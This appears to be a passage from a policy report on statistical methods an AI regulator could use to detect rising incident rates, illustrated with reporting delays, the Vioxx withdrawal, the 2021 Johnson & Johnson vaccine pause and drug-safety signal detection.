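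For serious incidents, the correction for the newest quarter is close to useless. On average, only half a report has arrived, so 61% of the time there are none and simple division gives an estimate of zero. A single report gives an estimate of 4, twice the true figure. The regulator can do better by using the whole year's incomplete count with a lower threshold of 6, which gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 38% chance of detecting the doubling. Waiting nine months for the remaining reports would raise the chance of detection to 55% but delay any action.

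### When the delay itself changes

The correction assumes that reports keep arriving at the same speed. Suppose near misses stay at 10 a quarter, but a new deadline raises the share reported in the same quarter from 25% to 50%. The regulator receives 5 reports, divides by the old 25% and gets 20. Near misses seem to have doubled, although companies are only reporting them sooner. If lawyers instead start checking every report and the share falls to 12.5%, the regulator would miss a real doubling to 20 near misses, because only 2.5 reports would arrive in the same quarter and the estimate would still be 2.5 / 0.25 = 10.

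A scandal can cause a different error by prompting companies to search their files and report incidents from years ago. An old quarter with 10 reports might then have 20, of which only 12.5% arrived promptly. A regulator that recalculates completeness from such quarters would multiply its newest count by eight, even though the reason the old reports were late may not apply to new ones.

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't model changing delays. Using only recent data to estimate completeness helps it adapt, but leaves fewer reports to estimate from. A longer history gave better results in German COVID-19 data but worse results in the norovirus data, apparently because the norovirus reporting delays had shifted.

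An AI regulator could ask companies to state in every report when the incident happened, when they discovered it, and when they filed the report. A new deadline should shorten only the time between discovery and filing, and the regulator could use these dates to check whether it did. Until the regulator knows the new pattern of delays, it should publish a range for the total number of reports it expects. If 25% to 50% of the reports have arrived, 5 reports imply a total of 10 to 20. Later corrections to these estimates also complicate any test that the regulator repeats as reports arrive.

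### Vioxx

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that the drug company Merck sold as Vioxx. FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) gives the main dates. The agency approved the drug in May 1999. In June 2000, it received the results of VIGOR, a trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. The drug's label included this finding from April 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a trial called APPROVe found more heart attacks and strokes among patients on the drug than among those on a placebo.

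The label change came 22 months after the FDA received the data, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). Lexchin attributes more than a year of that delay to negotiations after industry objections. The text ended up in the "precautions" section, which is less prominent than the "warnings" section the FDA had wanted.

People still disagree about when the evidence was strong enough to withdraw Vioxx. The VIGOR trial's results could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, and Merck favored the second explanation. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) combined the available trials and found that by the end of 2000, Vioxx patients had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 4.3. Naproxen's protective effect was too small to explain the VIGOR results. The paper concluded that Vioxx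 should have left the market several years earlier.

In its defense, the FDA said the earlier evidence was hard to interpret. Kweder (2004), in *Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, told the Senate that APPROVe was the first trial to show a difference from a placebo. A placebo trial in Alzheimer's patients had shown no increase in risk at 14 months, and studies of ordinary patients disagreed with one another. Rogers, in *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, made a similar case for Merck and pointed out that the company acted within a week of getting the APPROVe results.

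Both sides can be partly right, because a prominent warning requires weaker evidence than a withdrawal. The combined trials seem strong enough to have justified a warning by the end of 2000.

Voluntary reports revealed the problem last. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) examined 2,422 reports of heart attacks among Vioxx patients in the World Health Organization's database. The reports first crossed a standard statistical threshold in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but the reports came after it. New reports surged in 2006 and again in 2008, so a trigger that counted reports by arrival date would have responded most strongly years after the drug was withdrawn.

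Health records might have revealed the danger much sooner. Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in European records by the third quarter of 2000. They didn't adjust for patients' other heart risks, and they note that getting access to such data can take six months to a year. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues looked for the same association in British records (*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, 2026). They found it two years after launch when they compared patients' use of the drug just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use, and three years after launch when they compared them with other patients. The quicker method can exaggerate the risk when use of a drug is rising. Researchers in both studies also already knew which danger to look for.

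AI developers' logs could serve the same purpose as these health records, since they exist whether or not anyone suspects a problem. They would be most useful for harm that happens inside the system, such as an unauthorized payment.

### How much harm accumulates during the lag

David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the Senate committee that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 additional heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study had produced a lower figure, nearly 28,000. In the European records that Patadia and colleagues studied, use of the drug kept growing until early 2004, more than three years after its association with heart attacks had become visible.

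AI use can grow faster. Suppose it doubles every six months, which means it quadruples every year. Driverless miles in the United States roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025 and ChatGPT messages grew almost sixfold, so this is a plausible rate. If people start at E₀ million hours a year, they are using agents at a rate of E₀ × 4ᵗ after t years. With a harm rate of r incidents per million hours, the number of incidents during a lag of L years is

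$$H(L) = \int_0^L rE_0\,4^t\,dt = rE_0\,\frac{4^L-1}{\ln 4}$$

In the running example, E₀ is 100 and the harm rate has doubled to 0.8, so rE₀ is 80 incidents a year.

| Lag | Incidents if use stays constant | Incidents if use doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 40 | 58 |
| 1 year | 80 | 173 |
| 18 months | 120 | 404 |
| 2 years | 160 | 866 |
| 3 years | 240 | 3,636 |

Half the incidents in each column would have happened even at the old harm rate. The three-year figure also assumes that use keeps doubling and that nobody fixes the fault, though a fix becomes more likely as the harm grows.

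With a two-year lag, 462 of the 866 incidents happen in the last six months, so cutting the lag to 18 months would prevent more than half of the total if the new rule worked completely. Time saved at any stage comes off the end of the lag, when use is highest. Cutting six months from the analysis would prevent far more incidents than cutting 12 days from a reporting deadline.

Growth in use also makes reporting delays more misleading. When use doubles every six months, more of the year's incidents happen in the final quarters, for which a smaller share of reports has arrived. With the delays in the running example, the regulator would have only 52% of the year's reports by the end of December, compared with 63% if use were constant. Its usage data would be complete, so if it divided the reports received so far by the hours of use, a doubled harm rate would appear to have risen by only 4%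 (2 × 0.52 = 1.04). Correcting each quarter separately for missing reports before adding up the year would remove this bias, but the estimate would depend heavily on the newest and least certain quarter.

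## Inferring a rise from a few incidents

Once all the reports for a year have arrived, the regulator in the running example has a final count, but the count is still small. Suppose the regulator expected 4 reports and received 8 or 9, while use stayed the same. It has to decide whether this is bad luck or a real increase.

### Testing against a known baseline

The standard method is a significance test. The regulator assumes that nothing has changed, calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a count at least this high, and acts only if it is below 5%. The test is one-sided because a fall in reports would not lead to stricter rules.

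If the regulator knows the long-run average is 4 reports a year, it can expect 8 or more by chance in 5.1% of years and 9 or more in 2.1%. Eight reports narrowly fail the test, so the threshold is 9. These figures assume one test a year. Checking the count every month would produce more false alarms.

The weakness of this test is its power, the probability that it detects a real change of a given size. If the harm rate doubles, the regulator should expect 8 reports a year but will receive 9 or more in only 41% of years. The test would detect a tripling in 84% of years and a 25% rise in just 7%.

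With full reporting, the regulator would expect 40 reports and the threshold would be 52. A doubling to 80 would cross that threshold in more than 99.9% of years, and a 25% rise would cross it in 41%. A regulator that expects only 4 reports has ruled out very little when it announces "no significant increase".

### When the baseline is uncertain too

The regulator may have only last year's count of 4 for comparison, and that count could have been unusually low. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) gives a way to compare two counts. If the underlying rate is the same in both periods, the chance that a report falls in either period is proportional to that period's exposure. The regulator can therefore take the total as given and check whether the split is surprising, without knowing the rate.

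With 4 reports last year and 9 this year, there are 13 in total. If use was constant, each report was equally likely to fall in either year, as with a coin toss. The probability that 9 or more fall in the second year is

$$p = \sum_{k=9}^{13} \binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = \frac{1093}{8192} \approx 0.13$$

Nine reports pass the test against a known average of 4 but fail it against a single year's count of 4. If use doubled, each report had a two-thirds chance of falling in the second year, and the p-value rises to 0.55. To pass the test, the regulator would need 12 reports in the second year if use stayed constant, and 21 if it doubled.

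A longer record makes a rise easier to detect. If there were 20 reports over the previous five years and use has stayed steady through this year, 9 reports this year would give p = 0.04. But that calculation assumes that today's agents are the same product as those of five years ago, which is hard to defend.

A rise can also be quite likely and still fail the test, though a p-value of 0.13 is easy to misread as evidence that nothing happened. *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) connects this kind of p-value with the probability that one rate is higher than the other. For counts of 4 and 9, if the regulator starts with almost no opinion about either year's rate, the probability that the rate has risen at all is about 87%. That figure is too high, because a regulator usually does have an opinion and a tiny rise may not matter.

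### Weighing the two mistakes

The 5% convention takes no account of what a mistake would cost. Suppose q is the probability that the harm rate has risen, C_F is the cost of a false alarm and C_M is the cost of a missed rise. Escalating costs (1 − q) × C_F on average, because it is a mistake only if the rate has not risen. Leaving the rules alone costs q × C_M on average. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

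$$q > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. If a missed rise is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%.

To find q, the regulator needs a prior, which is the probability it gave to a rise before the year's reports came in. Suppose the prior is 20% for a doubling and 80% for no change. Exactly 8 reports have a 14.0% chance of arriving if the harm rate has doubled and a 3.0% chance if it hasn't, so they are about 4.7 times as likely after a doubling. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by that ratio:

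$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 4.69 \approx 1.17$$

Odds of 1.17 to 1 are a probability of 54%.

That calculation assumes that companies report the same share of incidents as before. Suppose instead that the regulator assigns prior probabilities of 20% to a doubling of the harm rate, 20% to a doubling of the share reported, and 60% to no change. Eight reports are equally likely under either doubling, so the probability that the harm rate has risen drops to 38%.

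| Reports in the year | Probability of a doubled harm rate, if reporting is steady | The same, if reporting may have doubled instead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 8% |
| 5 | 13% | 14% |
| 6 | 23% | 22% |
| 8 | 54% | 38% |
| 9 | 70% | 43% |
| 12 | 95% | 49% |

Both figures for 8 reports are far above the 10% cutoff, even though 8 reports fail the 5% test. The last column can never exceed 50%, however many reports arrive, because more harm and better reporting would raise the count in the same way. A regulator in that position would learn more from auditing a few companies than from waiting another year.

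This regulator's prior of 20% is already above the 10% cutoff, so it should have escalated before it received any reports. Only a count of 4 or fewer would justify keeping the light rules. The regulator would escalate after 5 or more reports, a count that occurs in 37% of years even when nothing has changed.

That would be sensible if escalating meant a round of audits, but absurd if it meant a ban. The ratio of nine to one cannot hold for every response, since a false alarm does much more harm when it leads to a ban. A law that uses this method should set a separate cutoff for each response, with a low one for steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse.

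### Who sets the prior and the costs

One objection is that people can get the answer they want by choosing the inputs. With 8 reports and steady reporting, a prior of 5% gives a 20% probability of a doubling, and a prior of 50% gives 82%. An AI company could argue for the 5% prior, treat a false alarm and a missed rise as equally bad, and conclude that the rules should stay as they are. A campaigner could argue for the 50% prior, treat a missed rise as nine times as bad as a false alarm, and conclude that stricter rules are overdue.

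The objection is fair, but the significance test has the same problem, only less visibly. With a 20% prior and steady reporting, a regulator that ignores 8 reports and acts on 9 is using a cutoff somewhere between a 54% and a 70% probability of a rise. This treats a false alarm as between 1.2 and 2.3 times as bad as a missed rise. Few legislators would choose those weights for serious harm if asked directly.

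Elected legislators should decide how many unnecessary tests are worth one undetected danger, because that is a question of values. The prior is a factual estimate, which a technical panel could base on the record. For example, if the harm rate had doubled after 4 of the last 20 major model releases, 20% would be a reasonable starting point for the next one. Neither the companies nor an agency that would gain powers from escalation should set the prior alone.

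It matters more that they choose the numbers before the reports arrive, because a prior picked afterward is worth very little. The panel could also publish the result for a range of priors, say from 10% to 30%. With 8 reports, that range gives probabilities from 34% to 67%, all above a 10% cutoff but on both sides of a 50% one. If the cutoff is 50%, the reports haven't settled the matter and the regulator should admit it. The record for AI is so short that any prior will rest partly on judgment for years, so publishing a range seems safer than writing one number into law.

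### When there are no incidents at all

A year without reports is also evidence, though weaker than it looks. If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is close to 3/n. After n trials without an event, the 95% confidence interval for its rate therefore runs from zero to about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this result, known as the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

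Driverless cars are the best-known application. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they did no worse, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 / 275 million is about 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

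Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish driverless cars' safety before their release. Waymo's driverless cars have since covered about 271 million miles, but mostly in ordinary service. Measuring less severe harm takes much less driving. According to RAND testimony, the American injury rate in 2015 was 78 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, just under 4 million miles without an injury would show that a car did no worse than that.

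For AI agents, the regulator must also allow for missing reports. If there are no reports in 100 million hours of use, the upper limit is 3 reports, or 30 incidents if companies report one in ten. If a new model has no reports in only 1 million hours, the upper limit is still 30 incidents, but that is a rate of 30 per million hours, 75 times the usual 0.4. A clean record in a model's first weeks therefore gives the regulator almost no reason to relax.

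When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the 3/n rule may assign a side effect that nobody saw in trials a higher frequency than it really has. The 3/n limit is the highest rate that fits the data, so a regulator shouldn't treat it as an estimate of the actual rate.

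### Incidents that share a cause

The calculations so far assume that incidents are independent, but a single faulty update can cause several at once. The table gives results for reports that arrive in groups but still average 4 a year.

| How reports arrive | Groups per year | 9 or more reports, nothing changed | 9 or more reports, twice as many groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4 | 2.1% | 41% |
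| In pairs | 2 | 5.3% | 37% |
| In fours | 1 | 8.0% | 32% |

When reports come in groups of four, false alarms nearly quadruple and the trigger is less likely to catch a real doubling.

The regulator could count causes instead of reports, so that one bad update counts once. This would make the counted events independent again, but it would leave out how many incidents each cause produced. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face breach, and it would be misleading to record it either as 700 incidents or as an event no bigger than a single agent's mistake. The regulator would do better to track both the number of causes per year and the number of incidents per cause. If incidents per cause rise because more companies depend on the same few models, the danger has changed even if faults are no more common.

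### When one incident outweighs the rest

Counting incidents also gives a $10,000 loss the same weight as a $1 billion loss. Suppose that an ordinary serious incident costs $100,000 and that one in 400 costs $1 billion. With 40 incidents a year, the ordinary ones cost about $4 million a year. A billion-dollar incident happens once a decade on average, which adds an average of $100 million a year. About 96% of the harm therefore comes from incidents that don't occur in nine years out of ten.

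Suppose the share of billion-dollar incidents doubles to one in 200. Average harm almost doubles, but the expected number of reports stays at 4, so no test on the count could detect the change. Testing total dollar harm instead would not help much, because the total would be low in most years and enormous in a few, whether or not the underlying risk had changed.

For such harm, one very severe incident should be enough to start an investigation, without waiting for a statistical pattern. In the flowchart by Gomez and colleagues, for example, certain events lead to immediate escalation. The investigators would then ask how the incident happened and whether it could easily happen again, which they can't learn from the number of incidents. Whether smaller incidents give any warning of a disaster is a separate question.

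### Six blood clots

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women who had received it had developed blood clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. More than 6.8 million doses had been given by then.

The next day, Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, compared the six cases with the number to expect by coincidence. Clots of this kind affect roughly 0.5 to 2 people per 100,000 a year. Women aged 20 to 50 had received 1.4 million doses over 41 days, so the average recipient had been at risk for about half that time, or 5.6% of a year. At the highest background rate, the expected number was

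$$1{,}402{,}712 \times \frac{2}{100{,}000} \times 0.056 \approx 1.58$$

and at the lowest it was 0.39. Even with 1.58 expected, six or more cases would occur by chance only 0.6% of the time. Johnson & Johnson had a higher background rate, 2.64 per 100,000 among women aged 18 to 34, according to Healio's *CDC advisory group says it needs more info on J&J vaccine* (2021). Applying it to all the women aged 20 to 50 raises the chance to about 2%.

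The choice of group made a large difference. Across all 6.86 million doses, the same background rates would predict 1.9 to 7.7 cases, so six would look ordinary. Shimabukuro had a good reason to focus on younger women, who are more prone to these clots, but the CDC already knew that all six patients were women aged 18 to 48. Choosing a group after seeing the cases makes a coincidence look less likely than it is.

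Other evidence was more persuasive than this comparison. These clots don't normally occur with low platelets, so the expected number of cases with both features was far below 1.58. Americans had received about 182 million doses of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines with no reports of the combination. If all three vaccines had carried the same risk, the chance that all six cases would follow the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was about 2 in a billion. Lee (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Technical (VaST) Subgroup Assessment*, noted that the cases resembled those in Europe after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The European cases had therefore raised the prior probability that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine could cause such clots before the American cases appeared.

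A few reports can be strong evidence of a rise only when the background rate is very low. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* makes this point about a common drug-safety rule that requires at least three cases. Its proposers had in mind reactions such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, which has a background risk of about 0.00012%. But pathological gambling affects 1.1% of people, so some of a drug's users will have it by coincidence. The background rate of most AI harms has not been measured.

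A separate monitoring system based on health records had found no cases in about 113,000 doses, but that meant little. By the rule of three, it was compatible with up to 27 cases per million doses, about 30 times the rate in the reports. The vaccine's main trial, in which about 22,000 people received it, was also too small to measure such a low rate. One man in the trial had a case, and the FDA could not tell whether the vaccine had caused it.

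### Whether the pause was worth it

Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, gave a practical reason for acting quickly. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients, and four of the six had received it. Lee's group also pointed out that other vaccines were available, which made a false alarm less harmful. South Africa followed the American pause without having other vaccines available. PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?* describes a two-week delay there just as a large wave of infections was starting. The evidence about the vaccine was the same in both countries, but South Africa should have required stronger evidence before pausing.

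The CDC's advisory committee met on 14 April and decided it needed more information, according to CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) Summary Report* (2021). By its next meeting, on 23 April, there were 15 confirmed cases of clotting with low platelets and three deaths. The rate among women aged 18 to 49 was 7 cases per million doses.

The committee then weighed the errors much as the cost formula requires. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, report an estimate that resuming vaccination of all adults would cause 26 clotting cases over six months and prevent 586 to 1,435 deaths from COVID-19. The balance was much closer for younger women, for whom a million doses would prevent about six deaths and cause about seven clotting cases. The committee voted 10–4 to resume, and the dissenters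 wanted a stronger warning for younger women. The agencies lifted the ten-day pause the same day and added a warning about the clots.

The alarm turned out to be correct. *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization* (Farizo, Nair and Marks, 2022) reported 60 cases and nine deaths by March 2022 and treated the vaccine as the cause. The FDA then limited the vaccine mainly to people who could not or would not take another one. Despite hopes that it would, the share of cases that were fatal did not fall after the pause. But none of the patients who died had received heparin, which may be partly due to the warnings against it.

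The pause can't have prevented many clots. By the committee's figures, about 1.1 million people would have received the vaccine in those ten days, and about three of them would have developed the condition. If all 1.1 million had never received any vaccine, the same figures imply roughly 65 to 160 additional deaths from COVID-19. There would have been far fewer additional deaths if they took another vaccine or waited ten days. So the case for the pause depends on what the agencies learned and how people reacted.

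The reaction is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) pointed out that vaccination rates plunged at the same time in every age group, although the young had started later and far fewer of them had been vaccinated. If the cause had been a shortage of willing people, rates among the young should have fallen later. Kohler's undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process* (2022), estimated that the pause led to 11 million fewer vaccinated Americans by mid-June and as many as 500 additional deaths.

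Surveys suggest a milder effect. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in the trend in hesitancy, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022), hesitancy among the unvaccinated rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. Part of the earlier rise may have come from keen people getting vaccinated and leaving the unvaccinated group. But when the researchers described the pause to unvaccinated people, 43% said it made them less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, and 64% of those who distrusted the CDC said the same.

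The damage to confidence in Johnson & Johnson's own vaccine is clearer. Jacobson (2021), in *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence?*, cites a poll in which the share of Americans who considered that vaccine safe fell from 52% to 37%, while opinions of the other two vaccines barely moved.

Europe offers a better comparison because only some countries paused AstraZeneca's vaccine. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 9 countries that paused it with 19 that didn't and found no significant difference in overall vaccination. Kohler had vaccination figures for the United States but no comparison group, so the 11 million figure depends on a model of how many people would otherwise have been vaccinated. A loss that large is hard to reconcile with the surveys and the European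 results, though a smaller one remains possible. Even 500 additional deaths would far exceed the deaths that could have been avoided by preventing three clotting cases, so a regulator planning a similar trigger should count lost public confidence among the harms of acting, even when the reported risk is real.

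## Signal detection in drug safety

American officials could compare the six blood clots with an expected number because they knew how many vaccine doses people had received. For most drugs, regulators receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug, and an AI regulator without usage data has the same problem. Drug regulators therefore look for signals, which are patterns in reports that justify investigation but do not by themselves prove a cause.

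### Comparing shares of reports

The basic method compares a drug with all other drugs in the same database. Suppose the database holds 10,000 reports, and 100 of them name drug X:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 8 | 92 | 100 |
| All other drugs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Liver failure makes up 8% of the reports about drug X and 2% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other, while the reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds:

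$$PRR = \frac{8/100}{198/9{,}900} = 4 \qquad ROR = \frac{8/92}{198/9{,}702} \approx 4.3$$

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) and the reporting odds ratio (ROR) are close when the reaction is a small share of all reports. *Disproportionality analysis of biliary adverse events associated with fibrates* (Watanabe, Nagura and colleagues, 2025) gives a PRR of 3.71 and an ROR of 3.74 for gallbladder problems in Japanese reports about fibrates, which lower blood fats.

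If twice as many people took drug X, reports of liver failure and of the drug's other reactions would both double, and the PRR would still be 4. The same is true if doctors become twice as likely to report every reaction to the drug. This is a big advantage over a raw count. The ratio is still distorted when publicity affects the reporting of one reaction more than others. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. After fraudulent research linked the two, there were 42 reports in 1999, against 0.4 expected.

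A PRR of 4 doesn't mean that drug X quadruples the risk of liver failure. If the manufacturer halved the drug's other reactions, liver failure would make up 8 of 54 reports and the PRR would rise to 7.4, even though the drug had become safer. If a drug made every reaction twice as common, none of its ratios would change.

The patients who take a drug may also differ from other patients. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of stroke with insulin in the World Health Organization's database, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself causes strokes. Among reports that mentioned diabetes, 81 were of stroke with insulin, against 166 expected. Differences between patients can also hide a possible side effect. Finasteride, a drug taken mostly by men, had only slightly more breast cancer reports than expected overall (59 against 47), but among men it had 47 reports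 against 1 expected.

### Deciding which ratios deserve attention

Suling and Pigeot (2012) point out in *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* that a database with 15,000 drugs and 15,000 reactions produces 225 million of these tables. If chance produced a high ratio in only one table in 10,000, officials would have 22,500 false leads to review.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, proposed a screening rule that researchers still use. A drug and a reaction pass the screen if there are at least 3 cases, the PRR is at least 2, and chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. A value of 4 or more occurs by chance a little under 5% of the time. For drug X, it is

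$$\chi^2 = \frac{10{,}000 \times (8 \times 9{,}702 - 92 \times 198)^2}{100 \times 9{,}900 \times 206 \times 9{,}794} \approx 17.7$$

so liver failure passes easily.

Evans and colleagues tried the rule on 15 drugs that were new to the British market and had attracted the most reports. It produced 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known reactions, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further evaluation. The rule clearly detected real reactions, but these figures don't show how many known reactions it missed. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) says that measuring this requires a reference list of known reactions, and that the result depends on the list. It also says that the share of signals that turn out to be real falls the longer a drug is on the market, so a test on new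 drugs probably overstates how well the rule works. The method can also be far too slow, as it was with Vioxx.

A study by the European Medicines Agency used a different rule, requiring at least 3 reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. For drug X, the interval runs from 2.0 to 7.9. According to the agency's guideline, the choice of thresholds matters more than the choice of ratio. If a regulator gets too many false alarms, the guideline recommends requiring more cases instead of a higher ratio, because a drug that raises a risk only modestly tends to have a modest ratio.

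Bayesian methods deal with small numbers by shrinking the ratio. Suppose drug Y has 10 reports, including 1 of liver failure, and drug Z has 1,000 reports, including 100 of liver failure. At the background share of 2%, one would expect 0.2 and 20 cases, so both drugs have a ratio of 5. But the ratio for drug Y rests on one patient. Noguchi, Tachi and Teramachi (2019), in *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems*, describe a simple correction, there applied to pairs of drugs, that adds half a report to both the observed and the expected count:

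$$\text{Drug Y: } \frac{1 + 0.5}{0.2 + 0.5} \approx 2.1 \qquad \text{Drug Z: } \frac{100 + 0.5}{20 + 0.5} \approx 4.9$$

The correction effectively starts by assuming that the drug and the reaction are unrelated, a ratio of 1, and moves away from that assumption as reports accumulate. One report is weak evidence, so the correction pulls drug Y's ratio much closer to 1. It also makes some real but weak signals take longer to appear.

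### From signal to recommendation

In the European Union, a high ratio is the start of a procedure with several stages. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines them, and its *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) gives the usual deadlines. Drug X would go through them as follows:

| Stage | Who is responsible | What happens |
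|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agency, a national regulator or a company | Routine screening picks out liver failure |
| Validation | Whoever found the signal | Staff read the 8 reports, remove duplicates, and check whether the label already mentions liver failure |
| Confirmation | A designated committee member or country | Within 30 days, they decide whether the signal needs attention at EU level |
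| Prioritization | The EU's drug-safety committee | The committee sets a timetable based on severity, the number of patients exposed and the alternatives to the drug |
| Assessment | The same committee | The company usually has two months to send data, and the committee has 60 days to assess them |
| Recommendation | The same committee | The committee can recommend anything from routine monitoring to a new warning, a safety study or a full review |

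The evidence improves at each stage. During validation, staff can look for patients who recovered when they stopped taking the drug and fell ill again when they restarted it. Such cases are much more informative than the ratio. During assessment, the committee can add clinical trials, laboratory findings and health records. A confirmed signal still does not imply that the drug caused the reaction. If the danger looks urgent, regulators can take precautions before the assessment is finished.

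The European Medicines Agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, but only 33 of them, or 2.7%, reached the committee, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). The agency closed 894, kept 99 under observation and was still reviewing 175 at the end of the year. About two-thirds of the potential signals came from screening EudraVigilance, the EU's database of side effects, and most of the rest came from scientific papers.

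National regulators sent the committee another 27 signals, for a total of 60. The committee recommended new product information for 26 and a full review for one, which concerned hospitalizations of elderly people who had received a chikungunya vaccine. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 and had not decided on the other 21 by the end of the year. It therefore recommended action on 27 of the 39 signals it had decided on, or 69%. The longer record looks similar. Citeline, a trade publisher, reports that in the committee's first six years, regulators assessed 26,000 potential signals and the committee issued 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes.

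These figures are a strong argument against letting a statistical threshold tighten rules automatically. If every potential signal had changed a drug's label, regulators would have made almost 900 changes in 2025 that they decided against after reviewing the evidence. Some of those signals may have been real reactions that were already on the label. The screen is still useful for deciding what to investigate, even if most of its signals are wrong, because a false lead takes up only some staff time.

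According to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management*, the agency keeps a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause, and its staff give reports of them special attention whatever the statistics show. Companies must also notify regulators of urgent safety problems within three working days of identifying them.

### Masking

A ratio depends on the reports about every other product, so a surge of reports about one drug can hide a danger from another. Suppose drug W is known to cause liver failure, and a lawsuit brings in 1,000 new reports about it, 800 of them of liver failure:

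| | Liver failure | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 8 | 100 | 8% |
| Drug W | 800 | 1,000 | 80% |
| All other drugs | 198 | 9,900 | 2% |

The comparison group for drug X now has 998 cases in 10,900 reports, or 9.2%. The PRR for drug X falls from 4 to 0.87, and the signal disappears even though nothing about drug X has changed. *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect* (Maignen, Hauben and Dogné, 2017) measures this with a masking ratio, the PRR without the masking product divided by the PRR with it. Here it is 4 / 0.87, or about 4.6. Any value above 1 means drug W is hiding part of the signal.

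Masking has delayed the detection of real signals. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of severe muscle breakdown and account for 43% of reports of it in the World Health Organization's database. Fusaroli and colleagues found that the antidepressant venlafaxine did not show a signal for the same reaction until 2010. When they removed the statin reports, the signal appeared in 2003, with 14 cases against 6 expected, compared with 15 cases against 23 expected when those reports were included.

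The large number of reports about COVID-19 vaccines had a similar effect on some drugs. In *An exploratory study of the impact of COVID-19 vaccine spontaneous reporting*, Micallef, Dogné and colleagues (2023) recalculated 52 signals in the EU database without the vaccine reports. The vaccine reports had hidden five signals and created one. They had strengthened 35 of the 52, presumably because they added many reports of other reactions to the comparison group.

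Masking is usually mild in a large database. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) studied almost 50,000 pairs of drugs and reactions. They found that about 60% had some masking in the EU database, but that serious masking was very rare and mostly affected rarely reported reactions. But removing the product with the strongest masking effect revealed 974 new signals, some of them real.

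### Applying the method to AI incidents

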